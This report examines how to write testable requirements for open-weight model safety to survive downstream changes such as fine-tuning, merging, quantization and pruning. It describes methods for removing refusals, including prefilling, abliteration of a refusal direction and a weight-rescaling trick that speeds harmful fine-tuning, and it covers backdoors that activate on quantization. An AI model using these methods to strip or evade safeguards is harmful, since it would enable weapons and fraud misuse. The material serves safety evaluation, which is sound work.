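# Specifying which downstream modifications an open-weight model's safety should survive

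## What an open-weight release contains and what kinds of safety it can carry

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a language model uses to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. A current model has billions of weights, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. The same weights determine both what the model knows and how it behaves, so anyone who can change them can change either.

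Developers can share much less than this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications, programming interfaces (APIs) and downloadable weights, to releases that also include the training data and code and place no limits on use. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models on that scale. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by two to five months on some benchmarks, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models.

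People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that includes the data recipe the formal open-source definition requires. This matters for safety because someone who downloads the weights usually can't look up what dangerous material the model was trained on.

### What the developer hands over, and gives up

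An open-weight release is a set of files, typically the weights, a configuration file describing the model's architecture, a table for splitting text into tokens, a licence, and a model card, a document describing intended uses, test results and known limits. Some developers also include code for running the model, and a few include filtering software.

A developer cannot take a model back after publishing its files. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month at the time of the comparison. A host, meaning a platform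 that stores and distributes models, can delete its copy. Bengio and colleagues think deletion is a significant barrier to casual misusers, but it does little against someone who has already saved the files or can find them elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

The provider also loses monitoring when it releases a model's weights. When a model runs behind an API, every request passes through the provider's servers, and the provider can check who its customers are, look for misuse and close accounts. A downloaded model runs on someone else's machine and need not send anything back to the provider.

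### Filters, refusal and missing knowledge

If a user asks a model how to synthesize a nerve agent and gets nothing useful, there are three quite different possible reasons.

A filter, a separate program that screens a model's inputs and outputs, may have stopped the request. Companies that serve closed models rely heavily on filters, but users of an open-weight model can run it without them. Casper and colleagues call filters trivial to disable and leave them off their list of safeguards with a distinct role in open-weight releases. Filters are still useful to a deployer (whoever runs the model in a product or service), but they protect only that deployment, so a promise about the model itself cannot depend on them.

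The model may instead have declined because of a refusal-based safeguard, which is training that makes a model turn down harmful requests it could answer. Developers usually add this training late, after the long first stage in which the model gains most of its knowledge. If the model learned the synthesis route, it is still in the weights.

The remaining possibility is that the model answered but got the chemistry wrong. A model has a missing-knowledge safeguard when it never learned the dangerous material, usually because the developer filtered it out of the training data. An attacker then has no suppressed ability to release and has to teach the model something new.

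A standard safety test can fail to tell these apart. Such tests commonly report a harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils (often called the attack success rate in papers). A filtered system, a refusing model and an ignorant one could all score close to zero at release, yet behave very differently once somebody edits the weights.

### What people do to the weights

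A downstream modification is any change that someone other than the developer makes to a released model or to any model derived from it. The person or organisation making the change is the modifier. Seven operations cover most of what modifiers do.

- Full fine-tuning continues the training on new examples and lets every weight move. Modifiers use it to adapt a model to a minority language, or to legal drafting or medical note-taking.
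- An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. In the usual type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 it holds about 16.8 million numbers; B and A at rank 16 hold 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many. A company can keep one base model and swap in a different adapter for each client's house style.
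- Merging combines the weights of two or more models that share an architecture. The simplest recipe is a weighted average, a·θ₁ + (1 − a)·θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights and a is a number between 0 and 1. It needs no training data, and hobbyists use it to blend, say, a good coding model with a good conversationalist.
- Distillation trains a second model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of the first. The new model has weights of its own. A firm might distil a large model into one that answers customer questions on a phone.
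- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model of 27 billion parameters takes about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 13.5 at 4 bits, which is roughly the difference between server hardware and a well-equipped laptop.
- Pruning deletes individual weights or small groups of them, or sets them to zero, choosing those that seem to contribute least. The usual aim is cheaper serving.
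- Truncation cuts out whole layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many parallel sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each token, it can also cut out whole experts. People do this to fit a large model onto a single machine.

People can combine these operations, so a copy on a home computer may well be a quantized version of a merge of two fine-tuned models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps such lines of descent across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of its family trees starts from a single IBM model and has 146 derivatives. Merged models have more than one parent, which makes it harder to say which parent's safety training a given copy was supposed to inherit.

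### Why refusal is easy to disturb

The seven operations can weaken refusal even though none of them specifically targets safety. Two findings about how refusal works inside a model help explain why.

One concerns where in a reply the safety training acts. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with the base models they came from, one token position at a time. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

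D_t = Σ_v p_t(v) · log( p_t(v) / q_t(v) ),

where p_t(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v at position t of the reply, and q_t(v) is the base model's probability for the same token. The value is zero where the two models agree exactly. It turned out to be much higher over the first few tokens than later on. In other words, most of what safety training had changed was the opening: the models had learned to begin with phrases like "I cannot", and after that they ran much as before.

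The same work found that a base model with no safety training was likely to complete a reply safely if the reply was made to start with a refusal phrase. Training that changes only the opening words can therefore earn a good safety score, and the usual training process doesn't require a deeper change.

But whoever runs the weights can also choose the opening words of the model's output. In an attack called prefilling, an attacker writes the start of a compliant answer and lets the model continue, without changing the weights. Earlier work that *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) draws on found that the first refusal token typically appears within the first 20 tokens of a refusal, so the attacker has few tokens to get past. Fine-tuning can accidentally do similar damage. If every example in a harmless training set goes straight to a helpful answer, training changes what the model does in those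 same early tokens.

The description of safety training as shallow needs some qualification. The experiments in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that opens the assistant's turn and re-inserted it partway through a reply, which made refusals stronger. The model's internal state at that marker cleanly separated harmful from harmless content, and the separation grew clearer as the reply went on. Information about harm therefore persists deep into an answer, even when the model's output does not reflect it. Safety training also need not be shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment and commits to a decision before it replies, and in that model the effect of safety training spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision. However, overwriting the decision could still make the reply safer or less safe, and a person who holds the weights can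 overwrite it.

The other finding concerns the model's internal activity. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and a "direction" is a fixed pattern across that list. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) ran harmful and harmless instructions through 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and looked for the direction in which the average activity differed between the two sets. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction, scaled to length one and written r, was removed from the activity x at every step by replacing x with x − (r·x)r. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests.

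A modifier can make that subtraction permanent by editing the weights. Hobbyists call this abliteration, and it removes the internal signal that leads the model to refuse. It requires two lists of prompts and some arithmetic, but no harmful answers to train on. Refusal that depends largely on one direction and a few opening tokens has little redundancy, so rounding, averaging or retraining the weights for innocent reasons could plausibly weaken it while leaving general ability almost untouched. Whether a particular change does so has to be measured.

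### The copies people run

Altered copies of popular models vastly outnumber the originals. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, and the total had passed 3 million by the start of December. Alibaba's Qwen family is the most common starting point for altered copies. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March. Its August report, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. Google's models were second, with 82,506 derivatives. The latest figure for Qwen, in 凤凰网, is over 170,000.

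These totals depend on what one counts. In March the Qwen total was 113,000, or over 200,000 counting every model tagged with the name. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000.

Figures for quantized copies are rougher still. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the August report, gives 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format that people use mostly to run quantized models on ordinary computers. This total indicates only the order of magnitude, because one GGUF repository often contains several precisions of the same model and many quantized copies use other formats. But Qwen's own team published only 54 of the conversions, so almost all of this compression is done by people other than the developer.

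Most derivatives have hardly any users, so raw counts exaggerate their reach. When Wu and colleagues narrowed their crawl to models at least six months old and larger than 300 MiB, 967,002 remained, and only 66,909 had two or more likes. Downloads are a better measure of reach. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models whose developers or modifiers continued the pretraining, and 4% to quantized models; 7% go to models modified two or more times. If the first three groups do not overlap, about two in five downloads are of a derived model. This share does not count the many users who download an original model and quantize it themselves.

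Most of the safety evidence is about the original model, which the developer tests before release and reports on in the model card. Someone who runs a 4-bit copy of a fine-tuned version is running different weights. The harmful-compliance rate on the card may be accurate for that copy, slightly off, or badly wrong, and they can't tell which from the card.

To make a claim about the copies, a developer needs to specify a safety property, the modifications it should withstand, and the limits within which the claim holds. If the claim is testable, it is a survival requirement. An example is "The harmful-compliance rate stays below 5% on a named test after 4-bit quantization with a named tool," which someone other than the developer can check, unlike "The model refuses harmful requests."

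## Sorting downstream changes by operation, purpose and cost

A survival requirement has to specify which modifications it covers. A list of operations, such as 4-bit quantization, LoRA fine-tuning and merging, doesn't distinguish between purposes, and the same operation can serve opposite ones. A hospital might train a LoRA adapter on discharge summaries, while someone else trains one on compliant answers to harmful questions. Both would use the same software and get files of about the same size, and both could fairly call the result a fine-tuned model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) collected public fine-tunes of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, ranging from coding assistants to models whose makers had removed refusals.

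Knowing that a modifier meant well also tells us little about the resulting model's safety. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 1,100 dangerous medical questions, on subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, and had GPT-5 judge the answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 1.6% of the questions unsafely. One medical fine-tune of the Llama 3.1 8B model did so for 4.8% and another, UltraMedical, for 61.2%. Yet in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), an UltraMedical model was safer than its base, while several other medical fine-tunes were worse. The two results may not conflict, because answering questions about poisons and controlling a care robot are different tasks, but the label "medical fine-tune" still predicts very little about safety.

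### Four things to record about a change

The scheme proposed here sorts downstream changes by operation, whether they target the safeguard, who knows about their effect on safety, and cost.

The operation is one of the seven already described, or a direct edit such as abliteration. A tester needs to know the operation to repeat the change. If a copy has been through several operations, the record should also give their order, because quantizing a merged model is a different procedure from merging quantized models.

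Modifications can be sorted by purpose according to whether the modifier meant to weaken a safeguard. Someone who abliterates a model, editing its weights to suppress refusals, means to weaken one, while someone who shrinks a model to fit on a laptop does not, even if it then refuses less reliably. The record should name the safeguard, because a modifier may want to remove refusals on one subject and keep the rest.

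It is easy to overlook who knows what a change did to safety. The modifier may know, a later user may know, or nobody may. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic classifier flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2% before fine-tuning, and detected no change in English. Native Korean readers from outside the team confirmed the rise, but put it at only 40% to 75% of the classifier's estimate. A company that ran this fine-tune and checked only the English answers would have released the model without knowing about the Korean problem.

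Knowledge of earlier changes also gets lost as a model passes from one modifier to the next. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traced 3,471 original "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, whose makers had deliberately removed refusals, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Only 24% of the originals' makers also redistributed compressed versions. Most copies therefore reach users through someone who did not remove the refusals, and some of these redistributors run largely automated conversion services. Hugging Face's content warning does little to fill this gap. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models on the platform, and only 16.52% carried the warning. Many of the others have names that suggest they are uncensored, but a keyword search like the one 10a Labs used will tend to miss those that don't.

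Documentation is sparse for ordinary models too. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models, 14% of which had disclosed training data.

Cost includes skill, data and computing, which can vary separately. Abliteration needs almost no data, whereas teaching a model a subject that its developer filtered out of its training data requires documents on that subject. Casper and colleagues point out that even a fine-tuning attack thousands of steps long may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how much of an obstacle finding the training data would be.

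Estimates of skill go out of date quickly. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, grades hypothetical attackers on six attributes, including money (from under $1,000 to over $10 million), time (from less than a day to more than six months) and technical sophistication. An "intermediate" attacker can run and quantize models on their own hardware, but only an "expert" can fine-tune or abliterate them. That ranking reflects the difficulty of the underlying mathematics better than the difficulty of using the tools. According to 10a Labs, stripping refusals required working knowledge of a model's internals until late 2025, when a new tool reduced the job to a single command. Output of original uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. An entry for skill should therefore describe the skill needed to use the easiest available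 tool and include the date of the assessment.

Once someone has modified a model and shared the copy, others can download it without repeating the work.

### Four situations

Together, the aim and the state of knowledge produce four situations.

A side effect is an ordinary change that unintentionally weakens safety, as in the Korean result. Quantization can also do this. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model whose refusals eroded after conversion to 4 bits, without any retraining. If the modifier tests the copy, finds the damage and publishes the copy anyway, the weights stay the same, but the entry for knowledge changes, and arguably the modifier's responsibility does too.

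A planted flaw is a harmful behaviour that someone upstream hid in the weights and that a later, innocent change activates. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) study models that behave normally at full precision but misbehave once quantized. In one of their tests, the harmful-compliance rate of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0% to 82% after quantization. The person who quantizes such a model has no reason to suspect anything, because the version they checked behaved normally. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) showed in *Watch your steps* that fine-tuning can also activate a hidden behaviour. The user's operation looks the same as one that causes a side effect, but with a planted flaw someone else prepared the result and knows about it.

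Lawful removal means deliberately weakening a safeguard for a legitimate purpose. A security firm may want a model that will write working exploits against a client's systems, and a researcher may need a model that doesn't refuse requests in order to measure what it knows.

Harmful removal is the same act with a harmful end in view, such as running a fraud service or getting help with a weapon.

The four axes do not separate the last two situations, lawful and harmful removal. Both can use the same operation, target the same safeguard, involve equally well-informed modifiers and cost the same. Telling them apart requires knowing what the modifier wants the model for, and that information comes from contracts, credentials and conduct.

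### Removal with permission

Palette (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed attempt to build such information into a system. It is meant to let a provider relax refusals in one field for users entitled to work in it. For example, a vaccine researcher could get answers about a dangerous virus, while the model would still refuse questions about hacking.

Palette starts from the finding that refusal depends largely on a direction in the model's internal activity. It collects several candidate directions and scores each one by

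α·P_A − (1 − α)·P_D,

where P_A is the average probability that the model does not refuse the requests it is now supposed to answer, P_D is the same probability for requests it should still refuse, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the provider gives to helpfulness over caution. A separate measure penalises directions that disturb answers to harmless requests. An adapter on a single block of the network then learns to shift the activity for the permitted field and to leave it alone elsewhere. A provider can add adapters together for a user with more than one authorisation. Training takes minutes for a model of about 7 billion parameters on one consumer graphics card.

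The separation between fields is good but incomplete. Authorising chemistry cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusals of expert-level chemistry questions from 96.4% to 7.2%. Its refusals barely changed on cybersecurity, but on biology they fell from 93.3% to 75.2%. Authorising cybersecurity reduced its refusals of ordinary harmful requests from 99.3% to 85.2%. A permitted removal can therefore weaken other refusals. The refusals had also been hiding knowledge the model already had. In the authorised fields, it answered between 45% and 66% of questions correctly, compared with 1% to 5% before, when refusals counted as wrong answers.

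Tan and colleagues intend the adapters to stay on the provider's servers, where users can send requests but cannot access the weights. They assume that the provider has already checked each user's credentials, and they call authorisation an open question. Authorisation is harder for open-weight models because the provider's service performs the check. Someone who has the base model can make a comparable adapter without the provider's approval, and a leaked copy of the provider's adapter would work for anyone who had it.

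### Six cases

The table applies the scheme to six changes. The costs are rough and assume a small or medium-sized model.

| Change | Operation | Aims at the safeguard? | Who knows the effect | Cost to the modifier | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 4-bit build for a laptop | Quantization | No | Usually nobody | Low skill, little or no data, an ordinary computer | Side effect, if safety falls |
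| A hospital's medical adapter | LoRA fine-tuning | No | Nobody, unless the hospital tests for it | Some skill, a set of clinical examples, one graphics card | Side effect, if safety falls |
| A 4-bit build of a booby-trapped upload | Quantization | No, but the uploader's earlier change did | Only the uploader | As for the laptop build; the uploader bears the larger cost | Planted flaw |
| A merge with an "uncensored" model as one ingredient | Merging | Depends on why the modifier chose the ingredient | The modifier probably; later users perhaps not | Low skill, no training data, modest computing | Side effect or either kind of removal |
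| An authorised relaxation of refusals in chemistry | Adapter | Yes, in one field | The provider and the authorised user | Specialist skill, sample requests, minutes on one graphics card | Lawful removal |
| A refusal-free copy for a fraud service | Abliteration | Yes | The modifier | One command, almost no data, modest computing | Harmful removal |

The laptop build and the booby-trapped upload share the same operation, purpose and cost, and the person making one could not tell which it was. The medical adapter and the chemistry adapter may both be LoRA files. A list of operations would give each pair a single entry.

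### How other schemes divide the field

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) divides tampering into accidental and malicious according to the modifier's intent, with LoRA and full fine-tuning in both categories. That division suits a benchmark, but it has no obvious place for a planted flaw, where the modifier is innocent and someone else is malicious. It also classes lawful removal of safeguards as malicious, because its definition covers any intent to produce unrestricted behaviour. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) covers malicious and well-meaning modifiers, and usefully adds the malicious user who later finds a well-meaning modifier's weakened model online.

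Casper and colleagues survey 16 open technical problems, grouped by stage: choosing the training data, training a model to resist tampering, testing it under tampering, releasing it in steps, and tracing copies afterwards. One problem is deciding which modifications a worst-case test should include. Studies of tamper resistance have mostly used fine-tuning. The survey lists other changes known to impair safety that researchers had not yet tried adversarially against models hardened to resist tampering: pruning, low-rank edits, attacks on internal activity, merging, quantization, distillation and inserting backdoors.

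This list of operations is right for planning experiments but less helpful for writing a requirement. "Merging" could mean a hobbyist's blend of two well-behaved models or a deliberate attempt to weaken refusals, and a developer may want to set different requirements for each.

The survey also checked what developers reported about ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. For six of them, developers described filtering or curating training data for safety. They published tampering test results for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and did not mention training to resist tampering or methods for tracing copies for any of the ten. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may do things they don't report. Still, the reports on the other nine families don't show how the models behave after even the best-studied kind of change.

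Sorting changes by operation may require tracing a model's ancestry, because the operation may be unknown. Some tools can reconstruct this ancestry from the model's weights, but most assume a single parent, so they can't handle merged models. They also struggle with distilled models, whose architecture may differ from the teacher's. Mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons.

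### Cases that resist sorting

The merge in the table is hard to classify because people use uncensored ingredients for various reasons. 10a Labs found 547 merges among the models it linked to safeguard removal, and notes that merging can improve abilities such as reasoning. A modifier who picks an ingredient for its prose may still know that it refuses nothing. A workable test is whether they would have chosen the same model if it had kept its refusals. If so, the loss of refusals is a foreseen side effect, which is worse than an unnoticed one but still not an attack on the safeguard.

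Publication makes sorting by purpose difficult in a different way. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) removed refusals from ten base models to study the process, which is a clearly lawful purpose. The paper calls the work dual-use, and the researchers released most of the resulting models openly. Refusal-free versions of nine of the ten were already public, so the release probably added little. The researchers held back their versions of Google's Gemma 2 because its licence terms forbid attempts to get around safety filters. But people who download one of the released models get a copy without refusals, and their purposes may differ from the researchers'. A sorting scheme therefore has to classify what a particular person does at a particular time, because the same file can be both the product of lawful removal and the starting point for harm.

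A modification made for a lawful purpose can still lead to harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that OpenAI investigated an intrusion in July 2026 and identified one of its internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, as the main driver. That model was not open-weight, but a security tester who runs an open-weight model with its safeguards removed takes on a similar risk with less monitoring.

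It also matters which restrictions count as safeguards. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for political censorship and found that it echoed about 26% of a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A modifier who trains that out is removing a restriction the model acquired in training, but few people outside China would call it a loss of safety. Political censorship and safety refusals can also respond differently to the same modification. The LessWrong post *White box attacks on the best open weight model* reports that shifting a model's internal activity was extremely effective against political bias and much less so against safety refusals. A modifier who wants to remove only the political bias could still weaken the safety refusals by accident, so calling a model "uncensored" doesn't make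 clear which restrictions are gone.

### Whether intent can be read from weights

A model file doesn't show why someone modified it, so a sceptic might say that all this is useless in practice. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which looks for signs of tampering in a model's parameters, warns that anomalies there do not by themselves establish malicious intent. Even an explicit statement of purpose may not be enough. 10a Labs examined 1,643 software projects built around uncensored models, with code and descriptions that tell an investigator far more than weights do, and could classify only 25% as plainly malicious. The other 75% could have served good or bad ends.

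A model's weights sometimes show how someone modified it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a fixed procedure found the exact trigger word of a planted backdoor in all 14 ordinary test runs, though it missed two models when the experimenters took steps to hide the change. Such evidence could help a host decide that a model contains a planted flaw, but it would not show who planted it or whether that person was a criminal or a researcher.

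The objection would defeat a scheme that asked hosts to sort uploads by motive. It is less serious for a requirement that a developer writes in advance, because the tester sets the conditions and can use observable substitutes for purpose. The tester can specify harmless or harmful training data, ordinary settings or a search for the most damaging ones, and a small or large budget. Side effects and deliberate attacks then get separate tests that anyone can repeat. Lawful and harmful removal share one test, because a fraudster can remove any safeguard that a licensed security firm can remove with the same tools, though the difference between them matters when assigning responsibility for the result.

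## Writing a survival requirement that can be tested

A survival requirement has five parts: a safety property S, a set of modifications M, a cost limit B, a permitted loss ε and a usefulness condition U. With θ for the released weights and m(θ) for the weights after a modification m, it reads:

for every m in M with cost(m) ≤ B and U(m(θ)) ≥ (1 − δ)·U(θ),

S(m(θ)) ≥ S(θ) − ε.

No listed change that stays within the cost limit and leaves the model about as useful as before may lower its safety score by more than ε.

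### The five parts

S is a score on a named test, where higher means safer. The simplest choice is the share of harmful requests that the model does not fulfil, which is one minus the harmful-compliance rate. If the released model scores 0.97 and ε is 0.05, every covered copy must score at least 0.92. An unsafe model can also satisfy the formula if its copies are no less safe, so the developer should also state S(θ). The comparison is always with the original release. If testers compared each copy with the one before it, three successive modifications that each lowered S by 0.04 would all pass, even though S would have fallen by 0.12 in total.

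M lists the modifications, with tools and settings. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that anyone who claims general durability has to test against every kind of weight change an attacker might use, or else state exactly which changes the claim covers. A list that includes only fine-tuning is narrow. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources, without changing the weights. This report doesn't count these manipulations as modifications, but a requirement should specify whether it covers them.

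B limits the resources the modifier uses. When the modifier is hostile, B is an attack budget, meaning the training steps, data, computing and skill that the requirement assumes an attacker has. Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover longer attacks or different tools.

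The choice of unit for measuring an attack matters. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as options, and testers often count steps because that is easy. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) define resistance as the number of training steps an attack needs to bring the model's error on the attacker's data below a threshold. They distinguish a guarantee against a specified attack from a guarantee against a family of attacks, which can be no stronger than the fastest attack in the family allows.

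A limit on training steps can be misleading. A language model multiplies its "query" and "key" weights together to compute how much attention to give each earlier token. Multiplying the query weights by 8 and dividing the key weights by 8 leaves the model's outputs unchanged but alters how it responds to training. After 293 training steps on hazardous biology questions, one 6.9-billion-parameter model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions without this rescaling and 69.3% with it. The rescaling takes one pass over the weights and adds no training steps. The budget in a survival requirement should therefore include preparation, and should be stated in computing or money as well as steps.

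U measures general ability, and δ is the share of it that a modified copy may lose and still count as a successful attack. Hossain and colleagues set δ at 10% of the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped that limit and tuned their attacks for harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may agree to explain how to make a nerve agent, but the explanation is unlikely to help anyone. Counting such a model as a successful attack would make a safeguard look weaker than it is.

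The condition can also exclude too much. Someone who wants help with chemistry doesn't mind if the model gets worse at law, and Hossain and colleagues concede that a successful attack need not preserve general ability. U should therefore include a test of the skills needed to cause the harm. For ordinary changes, δ should be larger, because people run heavily compressed copies that have lost more than a tenth of their ability. Since U(θ) is the score of the released model, a developer whose hardening has damaged the model should also report its score from before hardening.

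### Measuring once or throughout

A tester can measure safety once, after a modification, or repeatedly while it is under way. The choice matters most for fine-tuning. As Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, point out, a model that stays safe for 400 training steps is much harder to break than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. Their test fine-tunes a model for 500 steps, mostly on biology text, and scores it every 100. Safety(t) is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong at step t, and Capability(t) is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral combines them:

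TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt,

where T is the length of the attack. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so in effect the TRI is an average over the attack. Multiplying the two scores at each step prevents a model from doing well by being safe at one time and capable at another.

Eleven models scored between 0.145 and 0.358. The lowest was a Llama 3 model hardened with TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks. Its capability averaged only 0.144 and its safety 0.917, meaning it got about 8% of the biology questions right. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer, which is different from not knowing the answer.

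The TRI is useful for ranking models but works poorly as a limit in a requirement, because it averages over time. Suppose two models both keep a capability of 0.5. One has a safety of 1 for 400 steps and then 0, while the other has a safety of 0.8 throughout. Over a budget of 500 steps, both have a TRI of 0.4, but the first has lost its safeguard completely and the second has lost nothing. An attacker can stop at any step and keep that copy, so a requirement should apply to the least safe checkpoint within the budget that still meets the usefulness condition. This may not be the last checkpoint, since Dahlgren and Muhamed saw models decline and then temporarily recover. The claim doesn't cover longer attacks, which might still succeed.

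Small differences in the TRI also mean little. The test used only 100 fixed questions per benchmark. Halving the batch size (the number of examples per training step) changed one undefended Llama model's score by 0.022, but a hardened model ranked above it by only 0.005.

### How many prompts are enough

A copy's measured safety will usually differ slightly from the original's even if nothing important has changed, so a requirement needs a decision rule. A common mistake is to conclude that the copy is equally safe because a test found no statistically significant difference. A small enough test will almost never find one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) recommends declaring a margin in advance and showing that the difference is smaller, using two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. The copy passes if the whole 90% confidence interval around the measured difference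 falls inside the margin.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used this rule with a margin of ±5 percentage points. The study was paired, meaning that the original and the copy answered the same prompts. For n paired prompts, the 90% interval extends on each side of the measured shift by approximately

1.645 · √((c − d²)/n),

where c is the share of prompts on which the two models get different labels ("fulfilled" or "not fulfilled") and d is the net shift in the rate. Suppose 10% of labels change, half in each direction, so that c is 0.10 and d is 0. That is realistic: Kaya saw labels change on 3% to 10% of prompts after conversion to 8 bits, with no significant shift in the overall rate.

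With 400 prompts, the interval is ±2.6 points, which is within the ±5-point margin. With 100 prompts it is ±5.2, so the developer can't make the claim even though the measured shift was zero. Pairing greatly reduces the number of prompts needed here. If each model had answered a different set of 400 prompts and fulfilled 30% of them, the interval would have been about ±5.3.

Even with 400 prompts, a copy with no true shift can fail by chance, because the measured shift will rarely be exactly zero. On the same assumptions, such a copy would pass about 87% of the time. If a requirement covered six such copies and their results were independent, all six would pass only about 44% of the time. With 800 prompts, the chance that all six pass rises to about 97%. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), a study of a technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check,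 used a tighter margin of ±3 points. A single copy with no true shift would need about 1,100 prompts to have the same 87% chance of meeting that margin.

Kaya ran into this problem when comparing a 16-bit model, built to reproduce a 4-bit copy's rounding errors, with that copy. The two should have behaved almost identically. On the first 150 prompts they shifted by +0.7 and +4.7 points, and the interval for the difference ran from −9.3 to +1.3. This result was too imprecise to show whether they matched, so Kaya reran the comparison on all 562 prompts, where the shifts were +4.8 and +6.2.

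The formal requirement limits only losses of safety, so only the lower end of the interval has to stay above −5. A two-sided margin is still worth reporting, because a copy that refuses far more harmful requests than the original may be refusing legitimate ones too.

### Which changes, and in what order

People who modify models combine operations, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Excluding distillation, which trains a separate model, leaves six of the seven operations described earlier. Because order matters, these give 6 single steps, 30 ordered pairs (6 × 5) and 120 ordered triples (6 × 5 × 4), or 156 chains of up to three different steps. With three settings per operation, the total is 3,528. Some of these chains make little practical sense, but the count also leaves out repeated steps, such as two rounds of fine-tuning.

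Even one type of modification is hard to test fully. Casper and colleagues note that a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, number of steps, algorithm and data, and that nobody yet has a general understanding of which configurations a tester can safely skip.

For ordinary changes, a workable plan is to test all six single steps, then the most common longer chains, such as fine-tuning followed by merging and quantization, and then a random sample of the rest. The random sample can catch failures the tester didn't expect, but it can't show that safety survives "for every m in M". If 12 of the 150 longer chains were unsafe, a random sample of 30 would miss all 12 about 6% of the time. A developer who wants to make a claim about every m in M has to limit M to chains it has tested. It should also fix the list before testing and publish any failures, since otherwise it could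 drop the chains that fail and report that every chain on the list passed.

If M is hostile, the tester has to search for the worst case rather than sample at random, because an attacker will choose whatever works. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of model and attack, and reported the most harmful result within their usefulness limit. The tester should also repeat each attack, because a single run can miss a failure. Qi and colleagues reran three published attacks on a TAR-hardened model, five times each with different random seeds. Two of the three had originally failed completely, but the best run of each attack brought the model's accuracy on hazardous biology above 60%, close to that of the unhardened model. Attacks designed around a particular defence are an even harder test.

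Averages can hide such failures. The TAR paper reports a mean over 28 attacks. Only two of them used LoRA, and those two largely broke the safeguard, so the mean gave little weight to the attacks that mattered most.

### Judges, broken replies and fixed prompts

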